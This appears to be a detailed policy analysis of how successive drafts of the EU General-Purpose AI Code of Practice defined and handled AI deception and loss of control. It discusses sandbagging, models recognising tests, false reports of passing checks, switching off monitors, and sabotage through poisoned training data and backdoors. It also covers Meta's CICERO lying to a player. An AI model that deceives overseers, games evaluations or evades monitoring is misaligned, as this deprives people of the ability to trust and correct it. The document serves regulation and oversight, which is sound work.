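The draft covered this risk in one line, which was easy to criticise. CDT Europe found the idea "quite fuzzily conceptualised" and asked how a company was supposed to evaluate or mitigate it. Hugging Face called it speculative, with no clear definition and no threat model (an account of what would cause the harm and how).

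Both organisations made two complaints. The first was about wording, which the Chairs could fix by rewriting the entry. The second was that there was too little evidence of the danger. Redrafting could not fix that, and the question of evidence became a major dispute in the spring of 2025.

ACT proposed limiting the whole taxonomy to risks that are foreseeable and "reasonably related to the intended use cases" of the AI in question. The group saw no public interest in covering "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases". It repeated this in nearly the same words when asked about the types, nature and sources of risk. The foreseeability requirement adds little, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk already covers "reasonably foreseeable" harms.

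The condition about intended uses would have changed more. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, and misalignment concerns behaviour that nobody intended. If a company sells a model for software testing and the model falsely reports that the tests passed, the problem would probably meet the condition because it is closely related to the intended use. A model that copies itself to another company's computers might not, since no one sells a model for that. A strict version of the condition would therefore have excluded a risk that Recital 110 expressly mentions, "unintended issues of control".

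Brundage and Ball shared the concern about vagueness and complained that the Chairs gave no detail on how to measure any of the risks. But they drew the opposite conclusion about loss of control. They wanted to limit systemic risks to those a developer can reasonably observe before releasing a model, and they thought loss of control qualified, along with cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. Under their proposal, companies would use formal evaluations and count only the "marginal" risk, the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing models.

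Their reason was partly fairness between companies. Nobody can measure a model's effect on "society as a whole" until people have used it for some time, so the first company to build a powerful model would have to assume the worst and take every precaution. A rival that released a similar model later could do less because the first model had caused no harm, even though the first company's precautions might have prevented that harm.

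Brundage and Ball supported their claim about measurement better for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks and weapons, they could point to evaluations that all the major Western developers were already running. They named no equivalent for loss of control. Testers can examine parts of that problem, such as whether a model can copy itself or tries to prevent changes to its instructions, but it is much harder to estimate from those results how likely people are to lose control of the model once it is in use.

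Deception makes that step harder, because a model that recognises the test could hide a fault and pass. Brundage and Ball did not discuss this. Their approach can still work, but a company would first need some evidence that its model was not hiding faults during the evaluation.

Counting only marginal risk also works better for weapons than for deception. If a new model gives a would-be poisoner no more help than existing models do, releasing it probably changes little. But suppose the new model and existing models all misreport one job in 500. The new model's marginal tendency to deceive is zero, yet if customers trust it with hospital software because it is more capable, the same rate of false reports can do far more damage.

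Other respondents focused on the quality of the tests. The Chairs had asked for "best-in-class" evaluations, a term ALLAI considered too vague to be useful. A company with little expertise in AI safety might run a minimal set of tests and sincerely believe that it had met the standard. ALLAI added that suitable tests were scarce because safety research lagged behind the technology, and that today's best method might soon be obsolete. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee asked for evaluations that others could reproduce and audit, and that involved experts from the relevant fields.

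During these two months, no one seems to have published the objection that the word "deceive" ascribes human motives to software. The closest is a footnote in Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), from March, which alleges an "anthropomorphization bias" in research cited to support the concern about loss of control.

### The burden on small and open developers

Hugging Face's complaint about cost followed from its complaint about evidence. Small developers and those who build models in the open depend heavily on shared tools and published methods. When researchers don't agree on what a risk is, they can't build tests that everyone uses, so each company has to invent its own, which the largest companies can best afford to do. Hugging Face also suspected that large developers could more easily satisfy requirements that rewarded a show of effort over results.

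Hugging Face suggested that the Chairs chose the topics on the list because several large developers had already published safety policies on much the same topics and could be expected to accept a Code that covered them. This is a plausible account of the politics, and it fits the list's resemblance to the 2023 paper on extreme risks, several of whose authors worked at such companies. It doesn't show that the topics were badly chosen. Companies that build the most capable models may be the first to notice certain problems with them, although they also have an interest in deciding which problems count. Hugging Face had its own interests too, since its business depends on people sharing models openly.

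CDT Europe also feared that speculative risks would use up the limited resources of small companies and collaborative open-source projects. ACT asked for lighter duties where foreseeable harm was smaller, ready-made templates, and outside evaluators to take on some of the work. It proposed support for small businesses, in the form of targeted guidance and minimal paperwork, as a performance indicator for the measure on identifying risks. This indicator would show whether the measure was easy to follow, but not whether companies had identified any risks.

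The Chairs had already answered this in their drafting principles, which called for measures that reflected a provider's size and simpler ways for small companies to comply, according to the official announcement, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The Code would also reflect the Act's exemptions for open-source models. More importantly, the duties on systemic risk applied only to the handful of companies that make the most capable models. Most app developers build on someone else's model, so they would not have had to assess loss of control.

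That answer works less well for a small team that does build one of the most capable models. ALLAI argued that such a team should meet equally rigorous standards for safety, testing and mitigation, because a model's dangers don't depend on the size of the company that built it. This seems right for loss of control, since a model that can evade its developers is no safer when there are only 30 of them.

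Larger companies had a different reason to oppose special treatment. When the second draft appeared on 19 December, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the draft treated smaller and larger developers differently, an idea it said legislators had rejected when they negotiated the Act. Another trade group wanted more relief for small firms, so the Chairs faced conflicting demands. CCIA Europe did not mention deception or loss of control in its statement.

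Hugging Face proposed a way to reduce the burden without lowering the standard for small companies. Independent researchers would study the risks and develop shared methods, coordinated by a body outside the companies, such as the AI Office's scientific panel. Developers would supply timely information about their models and apply the findings. Hugging Face expected this to produce solutions faster than work inside each company.

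The proposal has an advantage for assessing deception that Hugging Face did not mention. A developer has a commercial interest in concluding that its model is honest, and an independent tester does not. But companies would keep releasing models while researchers worked towards a consensus, and would still need an interim way to assess them.

### Harms that critics found missing

CDT Europe argued that the list of risks was in backwards order. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, loss of control third and discrimination last, although researchers had already documented bias in existing models. The group asked the Chairs to widen the entry on discrimination by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It also asked them to add sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. It wanted the Chairs either to rank the risks from least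 to most speculative or to state clearly that the order meant nothing.

CAIDP, a group that works on AI and digital policy, also wanted the Chairs to name "fundamental rights violations at scale". ALLAI proposed seven new risks, including job displacement, environmental damage, reliance on a few similar models and a "loss of human agency and autonomy". That last risk differs from loss of control because people can lose agency by gradually handing their decisions to models that work as intended and that anyone could switch off.

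The Chairs could reply that companies were free to add risks to the list. CDT Europe welcomed this but expected, probably correctly, that companies would prioritise the risks the Code named.

Brundage and Ball thought the list was already too long. "Less is more", they wrote, because a broad list would spread the attention of companies and regulators too thinly. They would allow later additions only for extreme risks that developers could measure before release, such as those that could cause the equivalent of more than $10 billion in damage. When they listed the risks that developers could measure in advance, they included all of the Chairs' six risks except discrimination. Their version would therefore probably have dropped discrimination, the harm that CDT Europe most wanted to expand.

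The disagreement was about what should qualify a risk for the list. CDT Europe asked for evidence of harm. It accepted the Act's view that risk combines probability and severity, but objected to giving priority to a risk whose probability nobody could estimate. Its standard keeps companies from chasing imaginary problems, but it also means waiting until real ones hurt somebody. Brundage and Ball's standard allows earlier action, but it misses harms that build up slowly across millions of ordinary uses. The case for listing loss of control is weak under CDT Europe's standard but strong under Brundage and Ball's, provided that the tests are good.

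Hugging Face made a different criticism, that the taxonomy almost entirely overlooked "unintentional" harms. It expected most systemic harm to come from companies deploying immature models too widely or in the wrong places. One of its examples was a model that summarises people's histories to help decide who receives unemployment benefits. Another was faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the one in July 2024, when a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

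The Chairs, however, had used the same word for misalignment. A coding model that reports a successful test it never ran could easily help cause such an outage, since engineers would ship the faulty code believing it worked. Anyone who took Hugging Face's preferred risk seriously would therefore want to know how often models make false reports, which companies are asked to examine under the entry on a "tendency to deceive." The company's objections to loss of control don't apply to that entry.

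Hugging Face also suggested supporting research on formal verification, which would help with both concerns. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, so an engineer doesn't need to trust the model's account of its own work, although someone still has to write the right specification.

### Requests for a stricter Code

ALLAI came closest to arguing that the draft was too weak on deception. It wanted a formal channel for the public to report problems with a model, such as "instances of deception or unexpected persuasive capabilities". Millions of users see a much wider range of behaviour than any test team, so the channel could bring in cases that no tester had thought to try. It would mostly catch clumsy deception, since people who still believe a false statement would not know to report it. The AI Office would also receive many complaints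 about simple mistakes, and without a definition of deception it would struggle to separate these from reports of deception.

ALLAI also opposed the phrase "substantial systemic risk", which the Chairs had used for cases that called for especially detailed work or a notification to the AI Office. ALLAI considered every systemic risk substantial by definition. Under the Chairs' wording, a company could have accepted that loss of control was a systemic risk, judged it less than substantial because nothing had gone wrong so far, and done less work on it. But if every systemic risk requires the most detailed work, companies cannot concentrate on the worst ones.

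ALLAI also wanted companies to ask whether they should build a system at all, and to be required to stop developing or deploying any system that posed a systemic risk. Taken literally, this would ban the entire class of models the Code was meant to regulate, because the Act defines that class by systemic risk. A narrower rule requiring companies to stop when they could not reduce a risk to an acceptable level would be easier to defend.

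Brundage and Ball wanted a shorter list of risks but more detail on whistleblowers. They proposed protecting all full-time employees of frontier developers who report concerns to a government authority in good faith and with direct evidence that their employer is breaking the AI Act. An engineer may be the first to learn that a model performed well in a safety test only because it recognised the test. If the employer ignores the problem, the AI Office might have no other way to find out.

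### Three weeks to respond

The Chairs published their second draft, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), three weeks after the survey closed, and in it they called the feedback "insightful and instructive". CCIA Europe complained that respondents had been given only ten days to review the first draft, presumably counting working days, and that it was unclear how the Chairs had dealt with hundreds of responses so quickly. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee later reported that the second draft included eight of its twelve recommendations.

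## The second draft of December 2024

The Chairs warned that the second draft was not final. Their changes might not be kept, and where they had left a passage unchanged, they "may not have addressed these aspects yet". But they did rewrite most of the entries on deception and control. In the text the European Commission published, the taxonomy is Commitment 3, and the first draft's six systemic risks have become five "selected" ones.

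Commitment 7 of the second draft required every Signatory to include all five selected systemic risks in its assessment and set risk tiers for each. At least one tier had to mark the level at which the risk became unacceptable. Under the November draft, a company could accept that loss of control was a systemic risk and still decide that it was not particularly relevant to its own model.

### From "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight"

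The Chairs renamed the risk "Loss of human oversight" and moved it from third place to last. It still centres on the inability to "oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI", but the Chairs added that this might lead to threats to public safety or "the realisation of other systemic risks". They also gave three examples, of which two are behaviours (evading human oversight and a tendency to "deceive") and one is a capability (automated AI research).

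An engineer who can read a log of everything a model does but can't stop it has oversight without control. If the off switch works but the log is false, the engineer has control without oversight. Deception mainly undermines oversight, because it leaves the switch working but gives the engineer no reason to use it, so the new name suits deception better than the old one did. However, the phrase "oversee and control", read literally, might require people to lose both, although the examples suggest that the Chairs did not mean this.

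This was the draft's biggest change on deception. The first draft had listed deception only as a source of risk, so each company had to work out for itself that false reports could lead to a loss of control. The Chairs now made that connection in describing a risk that every Signatory had to assess, though they still did not define "deception".

The second draft no longer listed automated AI research as a separate risk. Hugging Face had argued that it was at best a risk factor, and the Chairs moved it to the list of capabilities, in line with this argument. But they also kept it as an example of the oversight risk. This left the entry a little muddled, because all three of its examples are things that might lead to a loss of oversight rather than descriptions of the loss itself. A company would also no longer need separate risk tiers for automated research, only tiers for the wider risk that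 included it.

The draft also still did not define "powerful" or "autonomous". Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, called the draft a significant improvement but criticised its ambiguous language. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* warned that the section on systemic risk left providers a wide margin for subjective judgement.

### Changes to the sources of risk

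The lists of capabilities and propensities changed in many small ways. The table shows the changes that bear on how a model behaves.

| List | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Persuasion, manipulation, and deception | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Capabilities | Situational awareness | Self-reasoning |
| Capabilities | No entry | Automated AI research and development |
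| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent and/or values | Misalignment with human intent and values |
| Propensities | Tendency to deceive | Tendency to "deceive" |
| Propensities | Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" |
| Propensities | "Colluding" with other AI "to do so" | "Colluding" with other AI |
| Propensities | No entry | Lawlessness |
| Propensities | No entry | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI |

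The Chairs also deleted "dangerous" from the headings of both lists. They added that a model with one of the listed capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk, which addressed the complaint that useful abilities such as forecasting appeared on a list of dangers. They did not add a similar statement about propensities.

The second draft added quotation marks around "deceive", which "power-seeking" and "colluding" already had. Presumably the Chairs wanted to describe the behaviour without implying a human motive. But a company could not tell from the marks which part of the word's ordinary meaning to discard, so the entry was no easier to apply.

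Replacing "and/or" with "and" may have been only a stylistic edit, but it could narrow the definition of misalignment. A model that forges safety certificates at a user's request follows the user's intent but violates most people's values. The first draft clearly covered that as misalignment, while the second could mean that a model is misaligned only if it departs from both intent and values.

Lawlessness is the only propensity that the Chairs defined. It means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons", or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. A model seems to qualify if it lies to a customer in a situation where a human employee would be committing fraud, whatever one thinks about the model's intentions. The definition therefore gives companies a way to judge some cases of deception, which the entry on deception does not. The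 Chairs put "deceive" in quotation marks but measured models against the duties of persons a few lines later, which is slightly odd.

The entry on conflict covers the opposite of collusion. For example, two maintenance agents from different companies might keep undoing each other's repairs until the system they both maintain fails, without any deception or shared plan.

"Self-reasoning" is a poor substitute for situational awareness. The Chairs defined it as a model's ability to "reason about and modify the environment", including its own implementation. The term probably comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, which included self-reasoning as one of four areas. Shevlane and colleagues had described situational awareness as a kind of knowledge. A model needs that knowledge to recognise a safety test and behave well until the test ends, but it doesn't have to modify anything. One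 can stretch "reason about the environment" to cover this case, but a company would be less likely to think of it.

It was also unclear whether companies had to consider these lists. In Commitment 3, Signatories "commit to considering" the sources of risk, while in Measure 8.1 they "may consider" them. The Chairs had admitted that they had not spent much time making the parts of the Code consistent. A company could hardly ignore deception, which was now part of the oversight risk, but it might be able to ignore misalignment, which appeared only among the propensities and in the Chairs' drafting principles.

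### What the Chairs explained and what they did not

In a short note at the end of Commitment 3, the Chairs explained that they wanted to show how they had chosen the risks, make clear which risks companies had to start from, and leave room for others. They also wrote that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but that companies should consider them when analysing risk. This explains the milder heading on the capability list and probably the demotion of automated research.

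It does not explain why deception was removed from the list of capabilities, because persuasion and cyber-offensive abilities stayed on the list and are no more risks in themselves than deception is. The note also does not explain the new name for loss of control, the quotation marks or the removal of situational awareness. The reasons may have come up in discussion. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) mentions working-group meetings with live polls, and provider workshops whose minutes would be shared with participants in the process.

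Any explanation of why the Chairs removed the capability is therefore an inference. The most likely of three explanations seems to be that they trimmed the capability list to match the rewritten risk of large-scale manipulation, which lists "autonomy, persuasion, and manipulation" as the relevant capabilities. They may instead have wanted to avoid listing deception twice, although they mentioned automated research in two places. Or they may have worried that companies would suppress harmless fiction, although the same worry applies to persuasion.

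The deletion removed something useful, because a company needs to know how well a model can deceive before it can trust a measurement of how often it does. A model without the skills that Shevlane and colleagues had listed under deception, such as keeping track of what to withhold, tends to get caught, so testers can count its lies fairly accurately. If a model has these skills, a low count is much less reassuring, because the testers may have missed its more convincing lies.

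### How the Chairs chose the risks

In November, the Chairs had asked participants what should make a risk systemic. They now offered three groups of criteria. The first restates the Act's definition. The second covers whether the harm arrives quickly ("high velocity"), cascades through society, is irreversible, or can result from a small number of people or events. The third covers whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk, whether providers can assess it, and whether existing work has shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed.

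The Chairs wrote that they had used these criteria to pick the five risks, but they published no weights, threshold or scores. Most of the risks were already on the list when the Chairs were still asking for criteria, so the criteria may partly be a justification after the fact. Two of the criteria, velocity and cascading effects, come from the first draft's list of risk attributes. The Chairs dropped the rest of that list, including the distinction between overt and covert risks. None of the new criteria gives extra weight to harm that is hard to notice, which is the main problem with deception.

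Loss of human oversight fits the criteria about harm well. It is close to irreversible by definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published a month after the draft, describes scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". The loss could cascade into other risks, as the entry notes, and a single model with wide permissions might be enough to start it. The velocity criterion is a less certain fit. Software can copy itself in minutes, but people could also lose oversight over several years by gradually handing their monitoring to models. None of these criteria measures probability, so a risk could meet all of them and still be very unlikely.

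The practical criteria are harder to satisfy. The Chairs named four frameworks, including the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which has a section on loss of control. But it also reports broad agreement among experts that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind, because they were not capable enough. Another of the four, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is a voluntary G7 code that mentions neither loss of control nor deception. It covers models that copy themselves or train other models, in nearly the same words as Recital 110 of the AI Act. The legislators probably took this wording from the code. If so, the code and the recital are not independent evidence that the risk deserves attention.

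The interim report gave little reason to think that providers could assess the risk, because researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely a loss of control was. The Chairs set a lower bar, requiring only that methods "can reasonably be developed" and that someone had assessed "aspects of the risk". Loss of control meets this standard because testers can check whether a model is able to copy itself or switches off a monitoring tool. Few risks seem likely to fail this test. Nearly a year later, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) still found too little in AI research or other safety-critical industries to support a common, actionable definition. The case for keeping this risk on the list therefore rested mainly on how severe and permanent the harm could be.

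### Precaution, and a possible move to guidelines

The Chairs added a recital in which Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". The recital cites Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which deals with environmental policy. Roughly, the principle allows action against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. Critics had objected that nobody could estimate the probability of losing control. Under the recital, a gap in the data is not a sufficient reason to ignore a risk.

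The recital also commits companies to extrapolate from how quickly people are adopting the models and how quickly research is advancing. Extrapolation is reasonable for capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* found modest progress since May 2024 towards abilities that could undermine human control, including better programming, and a company could project that progress forward. There is no comparable trend for deception, since a change in training could make the next model more honest or less honest. The recital also applies only to identifying risks, so it gives no guidance on how much caution is enough once a company has found a risk.

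In a note, the AI Office suggested that some of the criteria and the lists of selected and additional risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines than in the Code, because all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, have to apply the Act's definition of systemic risk in the same way.

The argument is sound, because a voluntary document is a strange place to settle what a compulsory law means. But the move would have given the AI Office, rather than the independent Chairs, the final say on whether loss of human oversight belonged on the list. The note did not propose moving the list of sources, so the Code could have listed the tendency to "deceive" while the risk that made it important appeared in another document.

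### Deceptive behaviour during tests

The first draft did not require companies to check whether a model was distorting its own test results. Measure 10.4 of the second draft begins to address this by committing signatories to "striving to use methods" that minimise the risk of strategic underperformance, which the Chairs described as "sandbagging or strategic deception". A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it can. For example, it might fail a hacking exercise that it could have solved, leading its developers to release it with weaker safeguards.

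This commitment addresses underperformance, but a model can also mislead testers by behaving better than usual, for instance by reporting every failed software check during the evaluation and hiding failures afterwards. That is not underperformance in any normal sense, yet it hides the propensity that the taxonomy tells companies to look for. The commitment is also weak, since a company only has to strive for the result. The Chairs' proposed performance indicators for the measure count the engineering hours that a company spends on drawing out a model's abilities. For the highest risk tiers, the target was 75 per cent of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. More hours make it more likely that someone will catch a sandbagging model, but a company could meet the target without looking for one.

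Several neighbouring measures would help address deception, though they do not mention it. Under Measure 10.3, companies could show that a test was sound by varying its conditions and inspecting in detail what the model did at each step, which is how an engineer would discover that a report contradicts the log. They could also record how the test environment differed from real use, and those differences might let the model recognise the test. Measure 10.4 now covers propensities as well as capabilities. It also requires extra security when testers make a model more harmful in order to study it, partly to prevent "harmful actions by the elicited model". The first draft's security rules had concentrated on thieves and disloyal staff.

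Propensities get less attention elsewhere in Commitments 4 to 13. Measure 4.2 suggests defining risk tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or scale of use, but not by how often a model misbehaves. The safety measures in Commitment 11 include changing a model's behaviour, but the example given is refusing certain requests, which does little to prevent false reports on legitimate work. Commitment 6 is more useful because it requires a risk assessment before a company deploys a model internally, as well as before release. A company's own engineers may be the first people a model misleads, and the company would have to assess that risk before they started relying on the model.

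## The third draft of March 2025 and its definition of deception

The Chairs published their third draft on 11 March 2025 and gave participants until 30 March to respond, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) is the first draft to define deception. Its glossary defines the term as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This includes ways of achieving goals "that involve evading oversight", for example when a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms "or otherwise undermines human oversight".

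The glossary also covers grammatical variations, so its definition of deception applies to "deceive" throughout the section on systemic risk. The Chairs dropped the quotation marks they had put around "deceive" in December, presumably because they had now defined it.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, had already defined deception as "the systematic production of false beliefs in others" for the sake of "some outcome other than the truth". The Chairs used almost the same words for the first half of this definition and left out the second. They credited the *International AI Safety Report* for their definitions of open models but named no source for their definition of deception, so they may have taken the phrase from Park and colleagues or from someone who had repeated it.

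### What counts as producing false beliefs

"Systematically" excludes an isolated false statement that fits no pattern, but it doesn't exclude false statements that are rare. Suppose a model gives false reports only when engineers ask it to repair monitoring software, which happens in one job in 10,000. The rate across all its work looks negligible, but the false reports follow a pattern, so they are systematic in the ordinary sense of the word.

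A single serious lie in an unfamiliar situation is harder to classify, but a company can rerun the model 1,000 times from the same starting point. If the model tells the same lie in 300 of those runs, it is hard to call the lie an accident. Elsewhere in the draft, the Chairs suggested rerunning evaluations under varied conditions, but they didn't say how often a behavior must recur to count as a pattern.

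The verb "produce" causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that deceiving someone normally means succeeding, so an attempt that fools nobody doesn't count. Testers who keep their own log won't believe a false report, so on a literal reading a careful test could never find deception. The Chairs can hardly have meant that. A more sensible reading covers behaviour that would mislead someone without the log. Park and colleagues avoided the problem by referring to patterns of behaviour that "tend towards the creation of false beliefs".

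The definition concerns beliefs, so a true statement can count as deception. A model could skip the software checks that were likely to fail and then report, accurately, that every check it ran had passed. It is less clear whether silence counts. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception, since not knowing something differs from being mistaken about it. If a model deletes an error message, an engineer may falsely believe that nothing went wrong, or may have no belief about the matter.

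The definition also does not say who the "others" are. A company can use one model to monitor another, and it is unclear whether a monitoring model has beliefs. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts evaluation systems and other AI agents among those a model can deceive. This approach is more useful, because an engineer who relies on a deceived monitor is also misled.

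### Intent and honest mistakes

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who tells a friend about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and the friend expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that she deceived him, while many would say only that she misled him. The main clause of the Chairs' definition does not require intent, so a model that regularly caused such misunderstandings could fall under it.

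By contrast, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal to define terms in the Act itself, would have limited deception to intentional acts by an AI system that aim to distort a user's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. If the Code had used that definition, a company faced with evidence of false reports could have replied that nobody had proved what the model intended.

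Intent is difficult to prove. Some researchers treat the reasoning that a model writes out before answering as evidence of its intentions, but Chen and colleagues are unsure whether it reveals genuine intent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that a definition based on the intention to trick someone will also miss cases in which the AI system itself is the source of the manipulation. The Chairs were probably right to leave intent out of the definition.

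The decision to leave out purpose is more debatable. When Park and colleagues required an "outcome other than the truth", they meant that the false beliefs help to bring about some result other than accuracy, often one connected with the model's training. The model doesn't have to literally want anything. Their examples include CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO explained its absence to a human player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. A lie like this could help CICERO win by gaining the player's trust, whether or not it had desires.

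Without a purpose clause, the definition can cover unintentional errors. Suppose a country moves its tax deadline after a model's training ends, and the model keeps giving users the old date. The model systematically produces false beliefs, so on a literal reading it deceives them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) accepts this consequence. It treats any behaviour that reliably misleads others as deceptive, and includes an inaccurate learned picture of the world as a possible cause.

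The Chairs probably wanted a narrower meaning, because they listed a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability as separate propensities, though this isn't decisive because entries in the taxonomy can overlap. A purpose clause would not have settled every case. Park and colleagues treated confabulation as a separate problem, but they counted a model's repetition of popular misconceptions as deception when it resulted from training the model to imitate human text.

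Eight months after the draft, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to separate errors from deception without asking about intent. They look for false statements that a model makes more often when it benefits from them, that recur in similar situations, and that bring about the benefit by changing what people believe and do. Testers could apply this to the false reports on software checks by giving the model the same job under two sets of instructions. In one, they would tell it that a reviewer approves work based only on its report, and in the other, that the reviewer compares the report with the log. If false reports fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent when the model expected the comparison, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation. The wrong tax date would presumably be the same under both sets of instructions.

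The broad definition helps regulators because a company can't escape it by arguing about the model's motives. Counting the tax error as deception also does little harm, since the error would have consequences only if the company connected it to a systemic risk. The danger is that a company could correct thousands of outdated facts and announce a large fall in deception without fixing the model's false reports about its own work.

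### Why the definition mentions oversight

The part about oversight fits awkwardly into the sentence, as if someone had joined two definitions, but its effect is clear. Elsewhere in the glossary, the Chairs defined "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a company that tested whether its model misinforms customers would also have to test whether it misleads the people testing it.

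The Chairs had good reason to insist on this, because a company can learn from complaints that its model misleads customers, but testers whom the model has misled have no reason to recheck their results.

The drawback is that a model can evade oversight without misleading anyone. For example, it might switch off a monitoring tool in full view of the engineers. This belongs in an assessment of loss of control, but few people would call it deception. The definition's wording leaves it unclear whether the evasion must also create false beliefs.

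The example of underperformance brings back some of the difficulty that the Chairs avoided by leaving out intent. A low score can result from a software fault or a task that is too hard. To show that a model underperformed because it had detected the evaluation, testers need to vary the signs that a test is under way. They could give it the same programming problems in an obvious test environment and in what looks like a customer's project. If it often fails in the test environment but succeeds in the project, and nothing else differs, the test environment is probably the cause.

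### The changes to Appendix 1

The taxonomy became Appendix 1, which listed four compulsory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The choice of these four caused a dispute that spring. The Chairs restored the name "loss of control" because respondents had found it clearer than "loss of human oversight". They kept "inability to oversee and control" autonomous models as the core of the entry but dropped the undefined word "powerful".

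| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to deceive | Not listed | "Capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" |
| Tendency to deceive | A separate propensity | An example of using capabilities in harmful ways |
| Evading human oversight | An example under the oversight risk | Part of loss of control, and a separate capability |
| Misalignment | With human intent "and" values | With human intent "or" values; alignment is also part of loss of control |
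| Knowing about a test | Not mentioned under self-reasoning | Part of self-reasoning |

The new description of loss of control includes capabilities and propensities related to autonomy, alignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, evading human oversight, deception and resistance to goal modification. It also covers models that conduct AI research on their own. Because the word "including" again makes the list a minimum, a company assessing this risk would now have to consider misalignment, which the second draft had left in the list of propensities.

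The change from "and" to "or" also helps, because a model that follows a user's intent but violates most people's values once again clearly counts as misaligned.

The third draft again included the ability to deceive, which filled a gap in the December draft. The Chairs also explained "self-reasoning" better. It now includes a model's ability "to know if it is being evaluated", the part of situational awareness that matters most for sandbagging.

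The third draft handles the tendency to deceive less well. It lists a tendency "to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", with manipulating and deceiving as examples. The word "harmful" adds a condition that the old entry didn't have. If a model regularly claims to have run software checks that it skipped, and the software happens to work, a company could say that no harm occurred, even though the habit is just as worrying when the software works. The new description of loss of control reduces this problem, because it covers propensities related to deception without requiring each false report to cause harm.

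The Chairs also made it harder for companies to ignore the list of sources. Measure II.3.2 required a company to develop at least one scenario for each compulsory risk, showing how the model could cause it, and to base the sources in that scenario on at least those in the appendix. But a company could still build its only loss-of-control scenario around automated research and say little about deception.

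Companies could now define tiers of risk by a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, although the glossary's definition of a tier still omitted propensities. As an example of an unacceptable tier for loss of control, the Chairs described a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors (hidden means of access) into the code that runs them. Such sabotage would usually depend on deception, because engineers who noticed the poisoned data would remove it. The Chairs also limited forecasting to tiers that depend on capabilities, so companies no longer had to predict when a model would start deceiving people.

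### Misleading the public and misleading overseers

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes harmful manipulation as the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially over several exchanges, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. Its examples include large-scale fraud and the manipulation of high-stakes decision makers.

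A typical case is a criminal who uses a model to hold thousands of friendly conversations with pensioners and persuade them to transfer their savings. The model does what its user wants, and the victims are members of the public. A model that deceives its overseers may instead be acting against the wishes of everyone involved. It misleads the people who are supposed to correct it, and the immediate result may be a single wrong line in a test report.

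Manipulation and deception can also occur separately. A model can manipulate a frightened person using only true statements. It can also deceive an engineer without trying to influence any decision, for instance by leaving a failed check out of a report.

Researchers can study manipulation by measuring whether conversations with a model change volunteers' decisions, but to study the deception of overseers, they need to compare what the model reports with what it did.

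Harmful manipulation and loss of control overlap when a model manipulates someone with authority over it. Suppose a model spends a week persuading a company's head of security that a monitoring tool is faulty, and she turns it off. This could be harmful manipulation even though she is only one person, because the entry requires large-scale harm rather than a large number of victims. It also falls under loss of control because it helps the model evade oversight. The overlap can also develop more slowly. Park and colleagues warn that flattering, agreeable models may lull users into handing over more and more authority.

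The Chairs also used the word "deceptive" in the manipulation entry, but there its meaning comes from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, while the other entry relies on the glossary. As a guide, the manipulation risk exists unless a company can rule out, without reasonable doubt, that the model would enable an AI system to use deceptive techniques as outlined in those guidelines, whatever the system's provider or deployer intends. This is a demanding default, and the Chairs set no similar one for a model that deceives its overseers.

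METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* mainly on the third draft. The sample policy divides loss of control into automated AI research and "deceptive alignment", and covers harmful manipulation in a separate section. A model reaches the unacceptable tier for deceptive alignment if it has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control undetected, even while people actively monitor its outputs. The scenarios include a model that hides its abilities during tests and one that produces subtly flawed safety research.

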